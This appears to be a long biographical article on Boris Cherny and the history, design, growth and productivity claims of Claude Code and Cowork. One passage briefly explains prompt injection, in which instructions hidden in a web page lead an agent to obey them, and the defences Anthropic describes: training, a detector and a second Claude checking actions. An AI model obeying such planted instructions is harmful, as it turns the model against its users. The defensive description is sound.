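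In December 2024 the project got approval to become a product. Six or seven people spent two weeks adding features such as a login and a way to report problems. There was little formal review. Cherny had already built automatic updates and usage data collection, so when a colleague complained, the team could sometimes get a fix onto that person's computer within minutes. They also used Claude Code to find and fix its own bugs.

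### The public releases

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview on 24 February 2025, alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The software developer Simon Willison remembered it as a bullet point in the model's announcement, according to AI Engineer (2026). Alex Isken, in product marketing, had renamed it from Claude CLI. Igor Kofman and Claude made the block-capital logo that appears at login late one night before the launch, and Meaghan Choi added Clawd, a small cartoon character.

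Cat Wu, the product manager, recalls that people who tried Claude Code before the launch liked the idea but ran into many bugs. She then read every permission request, often refused, and asked Claude whether it had looked at particular files. Austin Ray, an engineer at the financial software company Ramp, decided within five minutes that Claude Code would change everything and went from desk to desk getting colleagues to install it. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, asked it to add data compression to one of Bun's network features. It did badly at first but succeeded after several rounds of correction. Anthropic chose these stories for its own history, and it bought Bun in December 2025, so they are weak evidence of the typical user's experience.

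Anthropic made Claude Code generally available on 22 May 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry. The company launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 the same day. Cherny says this was when the product "just worked", and that he could soon use it to write about half of his code.

### Building for a model that did not exist yet

Cherny gives Mann much of the credit for the decision to build a product before it worked well. Mann had watched models improve since Anthropic's early days and expected that to continue, so he told Cherny to build for the model that would exist six months later. As Mann describes it, a team makes something that succeeds 20% or 30% of the time, and it may succeed 80% of the time with the next model and more than 90% with the one after that.

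Claude Code was so plain partly because Cherny's team expected a better model to make much of the extra machinery in other AI coding tools unnecessary. Cherny said in the Latent Space interview that a team that wanted a product for a wide audience right away would build something like Cursor or Windsurf, two popular AI code editors. The risk for his team was that the better model might come late or improve at something else, leaving them with a tool that failed most of the time.

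Claude 4 came out in late May 2025, about eight months after Cherny joined Anthropic. When Cherny told Ryan the story, the timing worked out exactly, with the release in "maybe March", "literally six months after starting the project". He may have been thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out closer to that date. Mann's advice still looks good at eight months, but a small team had to put up with a mediocre product for longer than Cherny remembers.

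His figures for how much code Claude wrote are also shaky. In the Latent Space interview, released about two weeks before Claude 4, he estimated that Claude had written 80% or 90% of Claude Code's code, with a lot of human review. He later recalled that Claude's share of his own code rose from 10% to about half once Claude 4 arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate. The earlier estimate covers the whole team, but he was one of its main programmers. Neither account is based on a published measurement.

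### Who created Claude Code

Anthropic calls Cherny the "creator of Claude Code", for instance in its *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026), and he told Platformer, "I built that." It is fair to call him the program's creator, because he wrote the first version without anyone asking for it in that form, saw its potential while most of his colleagues ignored it, and pushed to get the people needed to finish it.

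Cherny deserves less credit for the idea of a coding agent, which Anthropic's researchers were working on before he arrived. Claude Code depended on a model that could use a command line and edit files, and Drain and others had spent years on those abilities. Wolff had added an early agent feature to clide that used a half-finished change to infer what the programmer wanted. When it first worked, he jumped up and down in the kitchen.

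Wu joined because she was already using Claude Code to chart data and sending Cherny frequent comments. The team was looking for a product manager, and he told his manager that he wanted her. She describes her management as light. Most features come from engineers building what they wish the product had, and she handles the legal and marketing work that might delay them.

Labs also produced Anthropic's desktop app and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Cherny told Platformer that "a different person built MCP" and that two others built the app, though people sometimes also credit him with both.

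### Two weeks at Cursor

At the start of July 2025, less than six weeks after the general release, The Information reported that Cherny and Wu were leaving for Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Cherny was to be its chief architect and head of engineering, and Wu its head of product. Anysphere was an important Anthropic customer because many people used Claude through Cursor, but Claude Code had also made the two companies competitors. Cherny had praised Cursor in the Latent Space interview that spring and said he used it.

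Both were back at Anthropic about two weeks later. Cherny said on Lenny's Podcast that he had left because he admired the other company's product and team, but quickly realised that he missed Anthropic's mission and that working on a good product didn't make up for it. Similarly, he told Ryan that he had felt a strong sense of mission at Facebook Groups, never quite felt it at Instagram, and felt it most at Anthropic.

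## Leading Claude Code and his present role, 2025 to 2026

Two months after Cherny returned from Cursor in July 2025, around a dozen engineers were working on Claude Code. They released a new internal version whenever someone changed the program, 60 to 100 times a day, according to *How Claude Code is built*. Willison reported in July 2026 that the team tries new features on Anthropic's staff first and releases only those that employees keep using.

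Cherny leads the product and sets its technical direction. He seems to leave at least some of the people management to a colleague named Fiona, whom he called "our manager" when he spoke to Platformer in 2026. She hadn't programmed for 15 years when she joined the team, but now she does, as do the product manager, the designer and the finance specialist. Cherny thinks the strongest engineers are also good at something else, such as design or business, and he advises people in every field to become generalists.

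### Taking instructions out

Much of Cherny's technical direction involves removing things. Claude Code sends the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with each conversation. The team deleted more than 80% of this prompt for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In some tests the model did better without the deleted instructions, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026), a Chinese report of a talk he gave at Y Combinator. A rule that stopped an older model from making a mistake can hinder a newer model that wouldn't make that mistake. Cherny advises users to delete their own custom instructions every six months and restore one only where the model keeps failing.

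He uses the term "product overhang" for the gap between what a model can do and what products let it do, and one of his examples is the autocomplete tools of 2024.

Memory is a harder design problem. At a Computer History Museum event in September 2026, the interviewer passed on a question from the computer scientist Donald Knuth about whether Claude Code remembers its solutions or starts afresh each time. Cherny replied that saving information was easy, but the agent had to save the right lesson (Ko, 2026, *Boris Cherny at the Computer History Museum*). In an early version, asking for one blue button could create a lasting rule that all buttons should be blue.

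The permission prompts were the most complex part of the program in 2025. Asking before every risky action protects users only if they read the prompts, and people who see dozens a day start approving them automatically. A later feature, Auto Mode, sends the proposed action to another instance of Claude for a safety check. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026), Cherny says Auto Mode did better in tests than tired humans, though Anthropic presumably ran those tests itself.

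### Cowork

By late 2025 people were using Claude Code for tasks unrelated to programming, such as booking theatre tickets and monitoring tomato plants. Cherny likes to mention someone who installed a terminal just to do a tax return. This was the kind of latent demand he had admired in Facebook Marketplace, and in January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, a version for people who don't program. It can open and change files, control a web browser and work in other applications.

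Cherny said his team built Cowork in about a week and a half, with Claude Code doing most of the work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*). Cowork is essentially Claude Code with a friendlier interface, so the team started with an agent that had already been in public use for almost a year.

Cherny has used Cowork to send Slack messages to colleagues who hadn't updated a shared spreadsheet, and to buy a licence to dig for clams. He also had it book eight flights and five hotels. It worked for a couple of hours and made one mistake, a hotel at about $5,000 a night.

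An agent with access to someone's files can do more damage than a chatbot. Anthropic runs Cowork in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's real one, and it added protection against deletion after a user accidentally lost files. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the agent to find and obey. In January Anthropic acknowledged that agent safety was still unsolved. By August, according to Huxiu, the company could no longer reproduce a successful injection against Opus 5. It had trained the model to resist such attacks, added a detector for them and had Auto Mode check the resulting actions. Outsiders have more time to look and may still find an attack that works.

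### Growth

*Head of Claude Code*, published by Lenny's Newsletter in February 2026, introduced a podcast interview with Cherny by reporting that Claude Code accounted for 4% of public commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub and that its daily users had doubled in the previous month. The 4% figure, an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, leaves out private code, which is most of what companies write, and counts a one-line correction the same as a new program. The daily user figure must come from Anthropic, since nobody else can count those users.

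In May Cherny said demand for Claude Code had grown 80-fold in a year. "Demand" could mean users, computing or sales. Anthropic's revenue is a firmer indication, although it covers everything the company sells. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) puts that revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion in May and more than $65 billion in July.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call". Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* credits those gains largely to Claude Code and Cowork. Microsoft, however, began cancelling Claude Code licences less than six months after giving thousands of its engineers access, according to The Verge, as cited in *OpenAI Slips Codex Into ChatGPT as Microsoft Pulls Claude Code From Its Own Engineers*, a May 2026 newsletter.

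### From programming to managing agents

In February 2026 Cherny said he had stopped writing code by hand in November, but in June he told Fortune that he hadn't done so for eight months, which would put the date in October. Munis (2026) reports in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'* that Cherny told Lenny's Podcast in February that he still checked the code Claude wrote, because a program with many users has to be correct and safe.

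By May he had one Claude writing prompts for other Claudes. He told Platformer that he ran hundreds, sometimes thousands, of agents every night, for 5 to 20 hours each. A year and a half earlier, Claude Code could work for perhaps 30 seconds before going wrong. *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he told a Fortune conference on 8 June that he had managed a few hundred agents that morning, and that on some days he managed tens of thousands.

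Nobody can supervise ten thousand agents one at a time. The numbers get so high because agents start other agents. Suppose a company wants to translate 3,000 files into another programming language. One agent studies the project, writes rules for the translation and starts 3,000 subagents, one for each file. Another 3,000 test the results, and if 1,000 files fail, 1,000 more repair them. The engineer may have written only one prompt to start all of these roughly 7,000 agents.

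For example, Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, using a Claude Code feature for coordinating large numbers of agents. Cherny said in June that this took six days and would have taken a team of engineers about a year. Huxiu's account of a later talk by Cherny gives 11 days, so the two figures may cover different stages of the work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'*, warns against treating the project as typical, because Sumner knows Bun's code better than anyone.

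In September Cherny wrote that he had stopped managing separate sessions and was now using Projects, a feature that lets him type thoughts into a single conversation as they occur to him. Claude sorts them into threads and works on the threads in parallel on Anthropic's servers, even after he leaves the conversation.

A person's remaining work comes mostly at the beginning and end of a job. At the beginning, Cherny recommends giving Claude a goal, the constraints, a definition of finished and a way to check its own work. For the online shop that charged for delivery on $50 orders, an engineer might write that orders of $50 or more must get free delivery on every page, that prices must not change, and that the job is finished when tests for both the delivery code and the checkout pass. That prompt would make the agent less likely to stop after the first edit.

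Cherny says that automating one stage of programming moves the delay to the next. Once Claude wrote the code, engineers couldn't review it fast enough, so Anthropic had several instances of Claude review each pull request from different points of view. He said in June that they caught "pretty much every bug" and that a human still approved the change. The reviewers are the same kind of model as the one that wrote the code, so they may miss the same things. By July, a Slack version of Claude called Claude Tag was producing 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests, according to Willison. Engineers still reviewed critical changes themselves but increasingly relied on automated review for less sensitive code.

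By August, Anthropic was running 20 to 30 automated routines every day to delete unused code, add missing tests and merge duplicated functions. Claude had also begun to suggest features after reading bug reports and users' posts. Cherny says he often wakes up to finished pull requests with screenshots attached. Another of his routines collects feedback from social media every 30 minutes, but he prefers to answer users himself and calls this his favourite part of the job.

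Working this way has drawbacks. New engineers have told him that they talk to Claude so much that they hardly get to know the team, and Anthropic now encourages them to pair-program with colleagues as well. Responsibility for misuse is also unsettled. The computer scientist Alan Kay asked, through the interviewer at the museum, how blame should be divided between user and company when someone uses an AI product for hacking. Cherny said he had no good answer and would want lawyers and ethicists involved. Ko found this unsatisfying and thought every engineer should consider the question.

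### Measuring the extra code

Cherny and Anthropic have published several figures for what Claude Code did to the company's output, and they measure different things:

| Reported | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | almost 70% more | productivity per engineer, apparently counted in merged pull requests |
| May 2026 | about 250% more | code per engineer since Anthropic adopted Claude Code |
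| June 2026 | about 8 times as much | the company's code output, compared with 2021 to 2025 |
| October 2026 | over 45 times as much | code contributed per engineer per day from July to September, compared with 2024 |
| October 2026 | over 90% | the share of September's code contributions that Claude wrote |

A 70% rise is 1.7 times the old level, and a 250% rise is 3.5 times. Plotting these on one line with the later multiples would be wrong because the units and starting points change. Sources also disagree on the baseline for the eightfold figure. Goldman reports that Cherny measures it from the beginning of 2026, while Lichtenberg uses the 2021 to 2025 baseline from Anthropic's blog post, which is the better source.

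The last two figures come from a securities filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The 90% measures authorship, not productivity. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now has Claude write 90 of them, Claude's share is 90% and the output is unchanged. The figure also corrects Goldman's article, which gives the impression that Claude Code writes all of Anthropic's code. Cherny usually makes the narrower claim that Claude Code has written 100% of its own code since about November 2025. Wolff put the team's share at 90% in a 2025 talk, which is fairly close to Cherny's claim.

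None of these numbers measures how much more useful software Anthropic produces. An agent may write 300 lines where a careful engineer would have written 40, and the extra lines would count as progress. Anthropic acknowledged in its blog post that, for this reason, the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Cherny said in May that quality and stability had not suffered. He has also suggested a better test for other companies, giving Claude Code to one team but not another and comparing their speed, security and polish.

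### Head of Claude Code or Head of Applications

Cherny's present title is uncertain. Fortune called him head of Claude Code in June 2026, as did Huxiu in August and the Computer History Museum in the notice for his September talk, *In Conversation with Boris Cherny, Creator of Claude Code* (2026). But his AI Engineer conference biography, which was online in September and October, gives his title as "Head of Applications at Anthropic".

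Conferences usually get their biographies from the speaker, so the new title may well be right. The museum had published its notice by late August, and he could have changed jobs after that. A broader role would also make sense, since he was already working on Cowork as well as Claude Code, and by late September Anthropic had merged Cowork with its chat product. However, neither Anthropic nor any news organisation appears to have confirmed the change. "Creator of Claude Code" is accurate either way, and head of Claude Code is the most recent title that several independent sources support.

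Cherny's teammate Cat Wu, who had left for Cursor and returned with him in 2025, joined OpenAI in late 2026. She was the third prominent member of the Claude group to leave in less than two weeks, after Thariq Shihipar and Anthony Morris, according to 信報財經新聞's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*.

### Whether coding is "solved"

Cherny is best known outside Anthropic for saying that coding is solved. In May, when Platformer's Casey Newton suggested that engineers also need judgment and taste, he agreed and said people had taken the remark out of context. He said he meant the kind of coding he does, on fairly new and simple programs, and that the model still makes mistakes on the much more complicated code at large organisations such as NASA. He also said that typing code had taken up only about half of his day, and that he had spent the rest on users, planning and debugging. By August he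 was making a broader claim, that coding was close to solved for most development tasks.

Cherny bases his claim that others are catching up on a show of hands at Y Combinator. He asked a couple of hundred founders whether AI wrote all of their code. Half raised their hands, and one said it wrote none. Founders of very young companies have small, new programs, much like his own, so their answers don't show whether the same is true at NASA.

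In February 2026 he went further and predicted that the title "software engineer" would "start to go away" by the end of the year. He said everyone would code, "builder" would replace the old title, and the change would be painful for many people. The prediction is worded so loosely that a few companies changing their job titles would satisfy it.

He compares the change to the printing press. Before Gutenberg, he says, only about 10% of Europeans could read, and lords and kings employed scribes to read for them. Printing cut the cost of books by a factor of 100, and in 50 years Europe published more than in the previous thousand. Scribes no longer had to copy text and could spend their time on binding and illustration, and Cherny likens them to engineers who can now think about what to build. But copying books by hand did die out as a trade, so the comparison is less comforting than he makes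 it sound. Cherny also points out that schools took a couple of hundred years to adapt and that printing helped to set off religious wars.

Two other guests on Newton's podcast expected less upheaval. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that a "last mile" of human work will resist automation. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said that technology has become better at automating tasks but not whole jobs. Cherny's account of his work fits Manyika's distinction fairly well, because he is still busy even though Claude took over the task of writing code.

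Cherny gave similar reasons for Anthropic's continued hiring. He said his team is always short of good engineers because when each one can do more, the company finds more products worth building. He expects companies with less to build to need fewer engineers. He told Newton that in three years there would be 100 times as many people writing code, or using agents to write it, as there were then. A month later he estimated that 50 million people could code in the past. A hundred times that is 5 billion, more than half of humanity. The forecast only makes sense if it includes people who occasionally ask an agent for a small program, in which case it is little guide to how many people will be paid to write code.

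Manyika also worried that the people who benefit most from AI already have high incomes. Cherny replied that the winners of a recent Anthropic hackathon included an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter. This shows that people who aren't professional programmers can build good software with Claude Code, but not how many of them do.

The employment evidence from late 2026 is mixed and covers many occupations besides programming. The Stanford paper *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November, and youth hiring in Canada fell even in jobs with little exposure to AI. Cherny told Newton that computer science graduates could still find entry-level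 jobs, though he would encourage the entrepreneurial ones to start a company. The Stanford figures suggest that entry-level jobs are getting harder to find, at least for some graduates.
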